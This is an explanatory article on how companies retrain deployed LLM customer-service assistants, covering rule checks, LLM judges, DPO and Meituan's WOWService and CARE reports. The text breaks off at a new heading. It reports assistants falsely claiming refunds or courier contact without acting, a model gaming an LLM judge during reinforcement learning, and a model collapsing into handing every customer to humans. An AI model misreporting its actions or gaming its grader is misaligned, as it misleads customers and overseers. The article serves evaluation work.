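# Human-in-the-loop improvement cycles for deployed LLM assistants: how annotators, model judges and rule checks produce preference data

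## The improvement loop, the people in it and the terms it uses

A company that offers its customers an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) usually has to keep retraining it. Staff collect conversations in which the assistant failed, classify each failure, turn the failures into training examples, train a revised model and check it before it replaces the old one. The revised model also produces failures, so the staff repeat the process. Engineers call this a human-in-the-loop improvement cycle because people, language models and ordinary code share the work at nearly every step. Most of the detailed public accounts come from customer service, where the company can look up afterwards whether a refund or a cancellation happened. Checks that depend on such records do not work for an assistant that drafts essays, because its work leaves no comparable record.

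### Why one round of training is not enough

Users bring cases that nobody planned for, and the business changes after the model is deployed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the assistant at Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta, lists revised procedures, altered tools and hurried prompt fixes, any of which can make a previously correct answer wrong. Facts also go out of date. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Airbnb, cites a benchmark on which unchanged models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even with a search system attached. News changes faster than a refund policy, so this figure is at best a rough upper bound for a customer-support assistant.

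A less obvious reason is that the model has to handle situations that its own replies created. Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant that her blender arrived cracked. The assistant looks up the order and replies, "I've issued your refund of $40," but it never called the refund tool, the software that moves the money. Two days later she asks where the money is, and the model has to continue a conversation in which it has already stated the refund as fact. It will most likely repeat the error, saying that the refund is on its way and that banks take five days. Transcripts from human agents contain few situations like this, so a model trained on them has had few examples of how to correct the mistake.

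Jiang and colleagues found this error in their first training set and had to remove conversations in which an assistant claimed to have contacted a courier but the log showed no such action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes a travel assistant's transcript, which may end with a confirmed booking, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

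### Who does what

Operations staff, who include support agents, quality inspectors and annotators (people who label conversations), run the service and know what the policy requires. Trainers are the engineers who prepare data and train the model. They know how a batch of examples is likely to affect the model, but often don't know the refund policy. Most of the automated tools are rule checks or LLM judges. A *rule check* is a test in ordinary code, such as matching text or verifying a tool call, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade, compare or flag another model's output. An LLM judge used to find failures in traffic is called an *LLM detector*.

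| Step | Operations staff | Trainers | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find bad cases | Read conversations, pass on complaints | Decide which traffic to sample | Scan all traffic for suspicious conversations |
| Write rules | State what the policy requires | Turn the wording into code and prompts | Group similar failures |
| Test rules | Settle the edge cases | Measure errors, revise code and prompts | Replay old conversations |
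| Label | Decide the doubtful cases | Write the guidelines, track agreement | Label the clear cases in bulk |
| Build pairs | Write or approve the better reply | Balance the set, drop faulty pairs | Draft replies, check format and tool calls |
| Train | Report policy changes | Choose the method and settings | Run the training |
| Test for regressions | Review what no test can score | Maintain the fixed set of cases | Run and grade every case |
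| Release | Approve, then watch complaints | Compare versions, prepare the way back | Apply thresholds |

Anthropic's comparison of graders explains most of this division. Code is fast, cheap and easy to debug, but it fails on valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. Model judges can handle open-ended text and nuance, but they cost more than code, vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* puts the cost of a preference label at roughly $5 to $20 from a human and under a cent from a model. Because human labels cost at least five hundred times as much, no company will have people label everything, so each must choose which cases to send to them.

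### From a complaint to a working rule

A *bad case* is a conversation or single reply in which the assistant failed by the operator's own standards. Those standards are seldom complete in advance. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide based on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends that someone who knows the domain read at least 30 varied conversations and write free-form notes before any model suggests failures, then continue to about 100 with a model's help. The reader then sorts the notes into groups and counts them. According to the guide, starting from a finished checklist is worse because reviewers look only for the listed items and miss other failures, and because their idea of a good answer changes as they read. The guide also advises noting the earliest failure in a conversation, since later ones often follow from it. In the blender conversation, the earliest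 failure is the false claim, not the soothing message two days later.

Some bad cases are not useful for training the model. If the refund tool was down, for example, someone should repair the tool. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in a customer-service system that looks up help articles before it answers. The search put the right article among its top 50 candidates 96.76% of the time, but the ranking component put it first only 56.31% of the time. Changing the language model changed final accuracy by less than a point. Wu and colleagues therefore use each failure to fix the part that caused it. Some failures become corrections to the articles or the rules, some become training data for the ranking component, and some become preference data for the model that makes the final choice.

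Training on the system's own failures still improved accuracy. On 200 conversations that the team had held out, retraining the ranking component raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%, and preference training of the final model, with the old ranking component left in place, raised it to 90.5%. The two repairs differ by only four conversations, too few to rank them. But using a bigger or different model is clearly a separate remedy from training on the system's own failures, so the poor result for the first is little evidence about the second.

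Suppose the refund tool was working and the model simply skipped it. Operations staff now write a *quality-inspection rule*, a statement of one kind of failure precise enough for a person, a program or a model to check a conversation against it:

> The assistant must not tell a customer that it has issued a refund unless the refund tool has already reported success for that order.

A trainer turns the rule into a rule check:

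```
claim = reply contains "refunded" or "issued (a | the | your) refund"
proof = an earlier refund-tool call for this order returned "success"
flag  = claim and not proof
```

The code catches the blender reply, but it misses "you'll see the $40 back on your card by Friday" and wrongly flags "I haven't issued the refund yet". A judge can classify both correctly with a prompt such as "Read the conversation and the tool log, and answer FAIL if the assistant tells the customer, in any wording, that a refund has happened when the log shows none; otherwise answer PASS."

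Both versions need testing on old conversations before anyone relies on them. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a similar practice in software operations. Engineers who revise an automatic health check for a service can replay it against 30 days of stored measurements, which cover both ordinary days and known incidents. Each check's owner also sees estimates of how often it is right. The same procedure applies to conversations, though they are messier than server metrics.

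Say the shop's team assembles 200 old conversations, 40 with a false refund claim and 160 without. The team measures three things. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the check flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real failures. *Specificity* is the share of good conversations that it leaves alone. With invented but plausible results:

| | Flags | Real failures among them | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
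|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 30 | 27 | 67.5% | 90% | 98.1% |
| LLM judge | 45 | 36 | 90% | 80% | 94.4% |

The precision figures flatter both checks, because failures are far rarer in live traffic than in a test set that is one-fifth failures.

Reading the false alarms usually improves the rule as well. In one, a human agent had refunded the order the day before. The assistant looked up the order and correctly told the customer it had been refunded, but both checks flagged the reply because the assistant had made no refund call itself. The rule should have accepted any tool result that shows a completed refund. Staff amend the rule, trainers amend the code and the prompt, and the replay runs again.

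The number of examples such a trial needs depends on the type of check. According to *AI Evals*, a few passing and failing examples per condition are enough for a code check, but a model judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure. A small part of those may go into the judge's prompt, and the rest are split about evenly between a set for refining the judge and a set for one final measurement.

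### Labels, and how far people agree on them

Once a rule has been tested, the team can use it to label many conversations. Tools label the clear cases and people label the doubtful ones. There are always some doubtful cases, such as "Your refund is being taken care of", which might be a false claim or a vague promise.

*Annotator agreement* measures how often two labellers reach the same verdict on the same item. The raw percentage is misleading when failures are rare. If two annotators each flag 10 of 100 conversations and have only 5 flags in common, they agree on 90, the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that both passed. Two people who each flagged a tenth of the conversations at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Full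 agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

Low agreement often points to a vague rule rather than careless annotators. Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. The experts' agreement with each other also sets a rough ceiling for a judge's agreement with them. The AI Engineer's *How Shopify Built Sidekick*, a newsletter account of the e-commerce company's assistant for merchants, reports that the judge's agreement with human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.61 as the team worked on it, compared with 0.69 between the experts. At 0.02 the judge was useless, which the team might not have noticed without comparing its output with human labels.

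Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* calls thirty labels from a domain expert "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. This is sound advice on where to start, but thirty labels are too few to measure a judge precisely. If ten of them are failures, each one the judge misses lowers its recall by ten percentage points. The labels also go out of date. A changed refund policy, for example, is enough to cause *judge drift*, a loss of agreement over time between a judge and the people whose standard it is meant to apply.

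### From labels to training

A *preference pair* is one prompt with two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the blender example, the prompt is the whole conversation and tool log up to the point where the assistant went wrong. The rejected reply is the one the assistant gave, "I've issued your refund of $40." A support agent writes the chosen reply or approves one that a model drafted. It promises only what the log can support, and might read: "I'm sorry it arrived cracked. The order qualifies for a full refund of $40. Shall I send it to the card you paid with?"

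Trainers can use such a repair in more than one way, and Jiang and colleagues compare methods on the same set of repaired decisions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each successive piece of the text. It would use the chosen reply and discard the other. Zhou, in a series for O'Reilly, distinguishes this imitation from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and learns from a score which were better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model on both the chosen and the rejected reply, without a separate scoring model.

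Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, trainers fit a reward model to people's preferences, then train the assistant to earn a high reward without straying far from a *reference model*, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The ideal result of that training has a known form: the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. The number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become than it was under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two replies to one prompt cancels that term. If the probability that people prefer one reply depends on the difference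 in reward, as a standard model of preferences has it, the loss for a single pair is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen reply, y_l the rejected one, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the frozen reference model, d(y) the log-ratio of a reply between those two models, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

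When training starts, the two models are identical. Both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the chosen reply is +2, meaning that the reply has become about 7.4 times as likely as before, and that of the rejected reply is −3, meaning about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1:

- β times the difference is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5
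- σ(0.5) is 0.622
- the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474

With β at 0.5, the same movement would reduce the loss to 0.079, so the model can fit the pair while staying closer to its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this limit on drift as implicit because it comes from the comparison with the reference model inside the loss, with no separate penalty.

Each pair also gets less weight in training as the model learns it. The blender pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.378 after the movement above, while a pair that the model still orders wrongly has a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, which can widen even while the chosen reply becomes less likely.

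When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model can learn to game the judge. This happened at Shopify, according to The AI Engineer, until the team made the reward conditional on lightweight code checks. Shopify's *building production ready agentic systems* describes the resulting combination of procedural validation and LLM judges. This is a good reason to keep rule checks even where a judge outperforms them, since a rule check can detect a missing tool call however persuasive the model's answer is.

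### Regression tests and release

A *regression test* is a fixed set of cases that the team runs on every revised model to check that it still does what earlier versions did well. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on such a set and suggests adding failures that users report. The team adds the blender conversation with a simulated order system, and the model passes if every refund it claims to have issued appears in the simulated records.

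That case needs a counterpart in which the refund tool reports success and the assistant should tell the customer so. Otherwise, a model could pass by never confirming refunds, or by answering every complaint with a *handoff*, a transfer of the conversation to a human agent. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation combines several graders. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and left the ticket resolved, and a judge rates whether it showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

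Running each case once is not enough, because the same model can answer differently each time. Customers experience the model's reliability over repeated use, and a model that handles a case correctly 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of doing so three times in a row.

The *release gate* is the set of conditions that a revised model must meet before it replaces the deployed one. Shopify has an LLM play merchants with goals taken from real past conversations, runs several candidate systems against it and picks the best. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate (2026)* covers 38 evaluation runs of an LLM application over four weeks. The gate rejected the first two runs and passed the other 36. In the rejected runs, the score for how well answers cited their evidence had dropped to 50%, below the required 56%. These results show that a gate can stop a bad version, but not how many bad versions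 it would let through.

### How the loop came to run on live traffic

Preference training began with batches. In OpenAI's 2022 work, as Zhao and colleagues summarise it, annotators compared pairs of replies offline, and the model then trained on the finished set. The same year, Anthropic collected human feedback in repeated rounds, using fresh comparisons for each update. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the training methods changed: SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023, DPO in the open recipes of 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, and in 2026 many specialist models that developers merge back into one. Many rounds of training are now normal. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows developers generating new synthetic replies in each round, scoring them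 with a reward model or an LLM judge, and training on the result. Companies such as Airbnb and Meituan instead draw on customer conversations. At Airbnb, support agents label the assistant's suggestions while serving customers, which cut the time between model updates from three months to weeks.

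## A company report: Meituan's inspection rules and preference training

Meituan, a Chinese company whose app sells food delivery and other local services, described such a loop in October 2025, a year before its Keeta business reported on CARE. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents WOWService, the system that handles customer service in the app. It deals mainly with problems after a sale, and one conversation can involve a customer, a merchant and a courier. The team trains the underlying model in four stages: further pretraining on service dialogue, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

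Meituan's team first used more than a million examples for SFT, then found that fewer than 10,000 good ones worked as well, provided the pretraining was sufficient. The change cut training costs by 99% and raised the pace from about one new version a week to three or four. At that pace, any human check has to fit into a couple of days.

### The operational DPO workflow

The team's preference-training loop, which it calls "operational DPO", targets eight recurring types of failure, such as asking for information the customer has already given. The last column of this table lists whoever the written description names for each step.

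| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find bad cases | Continuous identification of failures | Not stated |
| Write inspection rules | Analysis and summary of the failures | Not stated |
| Test the rules | Edge cases for regular expressions, repeated prompt revision for LLM detectors | Not stated |
| Mine more bad cases | Inspection of conversations that the model itself generated | Automated tools |
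| Label | Annotation of the collected cases | Annotators, models and rule-based systems |
| Build training data | Screening and further processing | Not stated |
| Train | DPO, so that the model learns the latest rules | Not stated |
| Test for regressions | Automatic and manual evaluation on historical data | Tools and unspecified people |
| Release | Deployment, then the next round | Not stated |

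Cheng and colleagues say that operations staff, trainers and automated tools cooperate throughout, but they specify who does the work only for labelling. They don't say who writes the better reply in a preference pair, who can stop a release, or what score a new version must reach. An operator copying the workflow will have to settle these points alone, and they probably cause most arguments between departments.

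The team tests its two kinds of check differently. A regular expression, which is a text pattern that ordinary code can search for, can fail on cases that nobody anticipated. For example, a pattern meant to catch the assistant asking for an order number that the customer has already typed will also catch it appropriately asking which of two orders the customer means, unless someone thinks of that case and adds an exception. With an LLM detector, the team keeps revising the prompt until the detector identifies failures accurately. Cheng and colleagues do not say how accurate it must be, or on how many conversations.

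The team also says little about labelling. They don't report which labels come from people and which from models, or how often the two agree. The closest figure they give is for a judge they trained to score replies for reinforcement learning, which agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. However, most of the human labels were positive, and the judge tended to approve too much. If, hypothetically, 80% of the labels were positive, a judge that approved every reply would agree with the annotators 80% of the time. The team noticed the bias and changed the judge's training reward so they could weight approving a bad reply and rejecting a good one separately.

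The regression test is meant to catch *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities through new training. Cheng and colleagues describe an evaluation platform that could serve for this, although they don't explicitly connect the two. Two or three human assessors score each case without knowing which model produced it. Three automatic judges also check each reply in parallel, one for serious violations (scored −1), one for uselessness (0) and one for excellence (2). Any other reply gets 1, and a stronger model settles conflicts. The team aims for more than 95% agreement between the automatic and human scores, but doesn't say whether it reached that level. It also refreshes the evaluation set periodically. This keeps the cases realistic, but a regression test needs some fixed cases too, because a lower score on new cases may only mean that they are harder.

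### How the inspection system works

The same team built an inspection system that checks the assistant's replies turn by turn and feeds the failures back into training. A turn is one reply and any tool call that goes with it.

The system first identifies which service policies apply to the turn, choosing one or more labels that the team defined in advance, such as "identity verification" or "intent clarification". It then fetches the rules for those policies and checks them in order of severity. A mistaken refund, for example, ranks above a clumsy but acceptable reply. When the system finds a broken rule, it outputs an error label and a description of what went wrong.

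In the blender conversation, the system would give the reply "I've issued your refund of $40" a refund label. It would probably check the rule against false refund claims first, so it would look for the tool call, find none and report the error. It might never check a lower-priority rule about tone.

This design has two likely side effects. If checking stops at the first broken rule, as the description suggests, the system will undercount minor failures that occur alongside serious ones, which could mislead a team that uses the counts to decide what to fix next. Choosing the wrong policy also matters more than an error in a single rule, because the right rule never runs. If the system picked the right policy for 95% of failing turns and the rules caught 98% of the failures among those, it would catch about 93% overall, and better wording of the rules could raise that to at most 95%.

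The team runs the inspection both online and offline. The online inspection runs while the customer is waiting, so it uses only rule checks. If a check finds an error, the system can add the finding to the model's instructions so that the model reconsiders its reply, or trigger a *circuit breaker*, an automatic cut-off. In the offline inspection, when no customer is waiting, several prompted models work through a conversation in steps, people can add their own annotation, and the results go into training data.

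Tool use is probably easier to verify in WOWService than in many systems, because the model writes its reply and its tool command together in one structured output. An earlier design used one model to write replies and another to choose tools, and the assistant's replies did not always match its actions. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the blender refund, and the team addressed it partly by changing the architecture, before any preference training.

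The inspection system covers 10 categories of error and 36 specific items. Cheng and colleagues report that it catches 93.5% of errors (its recall) and that the online rule checks reach nearly 100% precision. They don't report precision for the offline model-based detector or for the whole system, so readers can't tell how often either raises false alarms. They also don't report recall for the online checks alone, and a narrow rule can be very precise while missing most failures.

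The missing offline figure matters more because the offline detector supplies the training data. A false alarm there can turn an acceptable reply into the rejected half of a preference pair, which teaches the model to avoid it, while a false alarm from an online check might delay one reply. Human annotation may remove many of these false alarms, but Cheng and colleagues don't say how many flagged conversations people review. They also don't explain how they counted the errors that the system missed, which is necessary to calculate recall.

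### Which conversations become training data

To decide what to train on, the team sorts the model's own conversations by three criteria:

| Solution correct? | User satisfied? | Good conversation? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | SFT |
| Yes | Yes | No | DPO or reinforcement learning |
| Yes | No | Either | DPO or reinforcement learning |
| No | Either | Either | None |

Human annotators judge whether the solution was correct and whether the conversation was good. The user whose satisfaction counts is either a model simulating a customer or a human rater playing one, rather than a real customer. The sorting can therefore cover conversations that no customer ever had, but a simulated user may be more patient than a real customer whose order is late.

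Conversations that pass all three tests go through further scoring and another check of the solution before becoming examples to imitate. For the bad cases in the middle two rows, a separate language model rewrites the reply to remove repetition or awkward phrasing. The original and the rewrite can then form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen reply. This is much cheaper than asking support agents to write thousands of replies.

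Cheng and colleagues compare the results on two satisfaction metrics, which they call only USM 1 (lower is better) and USM 2 (higher is better).

| Model | USM 1 (%) | USM 2 (%) | Repetition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.91 | 27.21 | 57.43 |
| Ordinary SFT | 38.56 | 40.61 | Not given |
| Self-generated good cases | 28.18 | 48.15 | 45.12 |
| Good cases and bad cases | 25.38 | 52.72 | 20.27 |

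Most of the improvement in satisfaction came before the bad cases were added. They account for 2.80 of the 27.53 points gained on USM 1 and 4.57 of the 25.51 gained on USM 2. The bad cases had a larger effect on repetition, lowering it by about 25 points after the good cases had lowered it by about 12, which makes sense, since removing repetition was one of the rewriting model's main jobs.

### The puzzle of the wrong solutions

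The last row of the sorting table covers conversations in which the assistant gave the wrong solution, and it doesn't assign them anywhere. This is odd, because any operator would call these bad cases, and a mistaken refund counts as especially serious in the inspection system. Later in the report, "incorrect solutions" is also one of the eight problems that operational DPO is meant to fix, and it improves the most.

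Cheng and colleagues don't explain this, but they are most likely describing two streams of data. The sorting table would then belong to a largely automatic process in which a model rewords replies. That model can make "your refund is on its way" sound warmer, but it can't detect that the customer was entitled to a replacement instead. If it improved the tone and kept the wrong solution, the pair would train the assistant to give wrong solutions in a better tone, so it makes sense to discard these conversations. Operational DPO also draws on annotators, who can look up the policy and supply the right solution.

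Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to the latest round of DPO. The correction could also have come from the reinforcement learning stage, where the model earns a reward of 1 for a solution that matches the standard answer and 0.1 otherwise, or from the business knowledge that the system retrieves while it answers, which staff can update within minutes. But neither explains the gain well unless something else changed in the same round. Whatever the source of the correction, a team that copied the sorting table without a second route for wrong solutions would discard its most serious failures.

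### What the preference training repaired

For each of the eight problems, Cheng and colleagues give a repair rate, the share of sample cases in which the model resolved the problem. "Before" refers to the model just before the latest round of DPO.

| Problem | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not clarify what the user wants | 34.52 | 40.70 | 6.18 |
| Asks redundant questions | 73.68 | 78.94 | 5.26 |
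| Gives false or unsupported information | 85.00 | 97.50 | 12.50 |
| Repeats earlier wording | 89.54 | 98.25 | 8.71 |
| Offers an incorrect solution | 65.51 | 100.00 | 34.49 |
| Fails to offer compensation that is due | 27.77 | 29.62 | 1.85 |
| Ignores a clear signal to compensate | 76.36 | 81.50 | 5.14 |
| Fails to move the process forward | 83.41 | 100.00 | 16.59 |

All eight rates rose, but two remain poor. After training, the assistant still failed to offer compensation in about 70% of the cases where it should have, and failed to clarify the user's request in about 59% of the relevant cases. To avoid either failure, the model must notice something that nobody has pointed out. When the system clearly signals that compensation is due, the assistant follows the signal about four times in five. This suggests that the model has trouble recognising when compensation is due, rather than offering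 it. If so, a tool that works out when compensation is due may be a better remedy than more preference pairs, which might do little.

The scores in the "before" column are surprisingly high for a collection of bad cases. The previous version already handled almost 90% of the repetition cases correctly. Perhaps the team collected many of them from older versions, or the model fails on them only some of the time. If the failures are intermittent, running the same version again would produce a different score, and small gains would mean little.

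Cheng and colleagues don't state how many cases they tested, but the percentages allow a guess. For redundant questions, 73.68% matches 14 cases out of 19, and 78.94% matches 15 out of 19 if the team truncated the figure instead of rounding it. The gain of 5.26 points could then come from a single conversation, although 28 and 30 out of 38 would fit equally well. Other rows also fit small samples. The compensation figures match 15 and 16 cases out of 54, again a difference of one. The figures for false information match 34 and 39 out of 40, and those for incorrect solutions match 19 and 29 out of 29.

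If the percentages are simple shares of cases, not every row can be so small, because no set with fewer than 193 cases produces 83.41%. The gain in moving the process forward therefore probably rests on at least 32 conversations. The improvement of ten cases in 29 on incorrect solutions is also unlikely to be luck. The score of 100% is less certain than it looks, though, because a model that still failed one time in ten would get all 29 cases right about 5% of the time.

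A larger concern is that Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 29 test conversations out of the training data. If some of those conversations also supplied preference pairs, a perfect score would show that the model had learned the corrections it was given, but very little about how it would handle new customers. The team also describes a consistent upward trend as the loop continued, but the table compares only two versions, which can't establish a trend.

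### The printed formula

The DPO loss printed in the WOWService report is not the standard one. For a single pair it is

$$
-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log P_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big]\Big)
$$

where y₊ is the chosen reply, y₋ the rejected one and P_θ the model in training. The reference model, part of the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived, is missing. The formula also divides by β where the standard loss multiplies by it, so that a higher β weakens the effect of a given gap between the replies instead of strengthening it.

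The two losses differ from the start of training. If the model gives the chosen reply a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, perhaps only because the chosen reply is longer, the standard loss still starts at 0.693, but the printed loss with β at 1 starts at about 10. The printed loss trains the model to close a gap that may have more to do with length than with quality, and it has no term that keeps the model near its earlier behaviour.

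Cheng and colleagues cite the original DPO paper as their method, so they may well have trained with the standard loss and simplified the formula in their paper. But an engineer who implemented the formula as printed would be using a different loss, with a higher risk of damaging the model's existing abilities.

### What the report can establish

A company's account of its own system is good evidence about how the work is organised. Meituan's account shows that a large operator found it worthwhile to separate fast code checks from slow model checks, and to keep people involved in labelling and regression tests. The disappointing results are also fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent such a small gain on compensation (1.85 points).

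The report is much weaker evidence that the loop made customers happier. Its summary mentions the deployment alongside satisfaction gains of 27.53 and 25.51 points, but these are differences from the base model in the earlier table. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether customers ever used that base model, or what the two metrics measure. In a separate test of a feature that guesses the customer's problem in advance, USM 1 starts at 18.2%, already better than the best result in the training comparison, so the score evidently depends on which conversations the team measures.

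One experiment in the report does have a control group. It tested a method for rewriting replies in telephone service, with 13,398 conversations in the experimental group and 13,288 in the control group. The resolution rate was 52.0% in the experimental group and 46.6% in the control group, a difference too large to be due to chance with groups of that size. But the experimental group had 3,589 conversations about order fulfilment and the control group only 2,301. A random split of similar traffic would almost never produce such an imbalance, so the groups may have differed from the start, or the new method may have changed how the system classified conversations. Also, the experiment tested SFT and reinforcement learning, not operational DPO.

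Meituan can run stronger tests than this. *ATLAS* (2026) reports a 14-day experiment on Xiaotuan, another of the company's assistants, with nearly two million users in each group. The system assigned each user to a group by a fixed calculation on the user's identity, and both versions ran at the same time, so a holiday or a change in the mix of customers would have affected both groups alike. Paid orders rose by 6.13%, though this measures sales more directly than correct answers. Cheng and colleagues report no comparable test of operational DPO.

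An operator also can't assume that the method will work on a different model or a smaller set of repairs. When Jiang and colleagues later tried preference training on a small batch of repairs at Keeta, the model collapsed into immediately handing customers over to human agents.

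## A report over six model versions: Meituan's CARE system

Keeta's assistant handles missing items, late deliveries, refunds and other after-sales problems in seven regions: Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meituan built CARE to train a cheaper in-house replacement and keep improving it. Jiang and colleagues' report, dated October 2026 and posted in November, follows six versions of the replacement, V0 to V5, between 30 July and 15 October.

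The in-house model, CARE-31B, is a retrained version of the open-weight, 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The team trained V0 by SFT on past conversations handled by the GPT-5.4 system, with some of the wording borrowed from human agents. One type of problem made up 37.8% of the conversations in an early snapshot, so the team divided the training budget as evenly as the available data allowed, first across groups of regions and then across types of problem.

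After that, the team trained each new version on the previous version's failures, while CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 served different customers at the same time. The two models' customer ratings therefore come from the same weeks. The WOWService report lacks such a comparison. Keeta has a financial interest in the result, because fully replacing GPT-5.4 would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

### Who does the work

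In CARE, an external commercial frontier model does nearly all the judging, whereas in WOWService annotators share the labelling with models and rules.

| Step | External frontier model | People | Code and the in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find failures | Scores, analyses and reviews conversations | May review cases that stay unconfirmed | Code fixes the evidence and checks the records |
| Find the cause | Weighs the evidence, writes a diagnosis | None named | Code replays the case where possible |
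| Fix components | None | Engineers and policy owners make the repairs | None |
| Build training data | Proposes a better decision and verifies it | None named | Code checks the format |
| Train | None | Not stated | CARE-31B learns from its own attempts |
| Test | Inspects simulated conversations | Not stated | CARE-31B handles simulated cases |
| Release | None | A person approves each version | Code computes the score |

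Jiang and colleagues use an external model to judge CARE-31B's replies because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. The external model's errors can still enter the loop. If it misinterprets a Saudi compensation rule, it may flag correct replies, attribute the supposed errors to CARE-31B and propose wrong repairs. A separate reviewer and a separate verifier check the work, but they may misinterpret the rule in the same way if the same model is used for those roles.

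### How inspection confirms a failure

The system inspects conversations that CARE-31B has handled, and it does so around the clock. It first freezes a batch of cases and the evidence for each: the dialogue, the tool calls and their results, the state of the order and the policy that applied. It then hides from the judges which model version wrote the replies, what quality scores the conversation already has and which experiment it belongs to.

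Without this step, a judge could flag a conversation because it came from a weak version rather than because of its content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) supports the precaution. In its experiments, labels that described a response as recent or attributed it to an expert shifted LLM judges' verdicts, and the judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the labels. Two models that did mention them still had verdict-shift rates of 37% and 32%. An operator therefore can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal this bias. Removing the labels is safer, though a judge may still recognise a model by its style.

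An LLM detector next gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It also records whether the defect is visible, how many places in the log support it, how likely the case is to be upheld on review, and how much the verdict depends on evidence missing from the log. A low rating, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but none is strong evidence alone, since a customer may, for example, give one star because the courier was late.

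Fully analysing every conversation would take too many resources, so the system selects a limited number from three groups. High-scoring cases with strong evidence are the most productive. Borderline cases, with scores near the threshold, show where the detector's results are uncertain. Exploratory cases come from low-scoring or rare kinds of conversation and may contain failures that the detector misses.

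Selecting only the highest-scoring cases would keep the detector from learning to recognize the failures it misses, even though it would find more failures on any given day. The system feeds confirmed failures back to the detector as positive examples, and suspicious cases that turned out to be acceptable as negative ones. A kind of failure that always scores low would never be analyzed or become a positive example, so it would keep scoring low and wouldn't show up in the reported failure rate.

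Suppose the assistant starts offering an expired voucher in 50 of its 10,000 daily conversations, and the detector gives all 50 low scores because the wording is polite. Selecting only the highest-scoring conversations would miss every one. If the system also drew 50 cases a day at random from the 9,000 lowest-scoring conversations, it would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one within a week, and a confirmed case would provide a training example for the detector. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many failures each group produced. The exploratory group's count would be especially useful for making a rough estimate of how many failures the detector misses.

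For each admitted case, an analyst model answers six questions:

1. What did the customer want?
2. Which procedure did the assistant follow?
3. What did it do or promise at the important turns?
4. Did that break a rule?
5. Is the evidence sufficient to say so?
6. If there was a defect, what type was it, what probably caused it and what might fix it?

Each conclusion must point to a place in the evidence. An independent reviewer then tests the analysis against the policy. If the reviewer finds gaps or contradictions, the case goes back for correction before the reviewer returns a verdict of bad, expected or inconclusive.

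A "bad" verdict must still pass a final check for a single identifiable faulty turn, complete evidence and a valid problem type. If the system can't confirm a case, whether because evidence is missing or the review crashed, it never counts the case as a failure or uses it as training data, though a person may look at it.

This is a good rule for choosing training data, but it works less well as a measurement. The *bad-case rate* divides confirmed failures by all conversations in the batch, so an unexamined or inconclusive case lowers the rate just as a good one would. If 1,000 conversations contained 60 failures and inspection confirmed 30 of them, the rate would be 3%, half the true figure. Jiang and colleagues describe the rate as a conservative lower bound, which is correct if the confirmed failures are real. But a model version would also get a lower rate if its failures were harder to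 confirm.

### Two refund conversations

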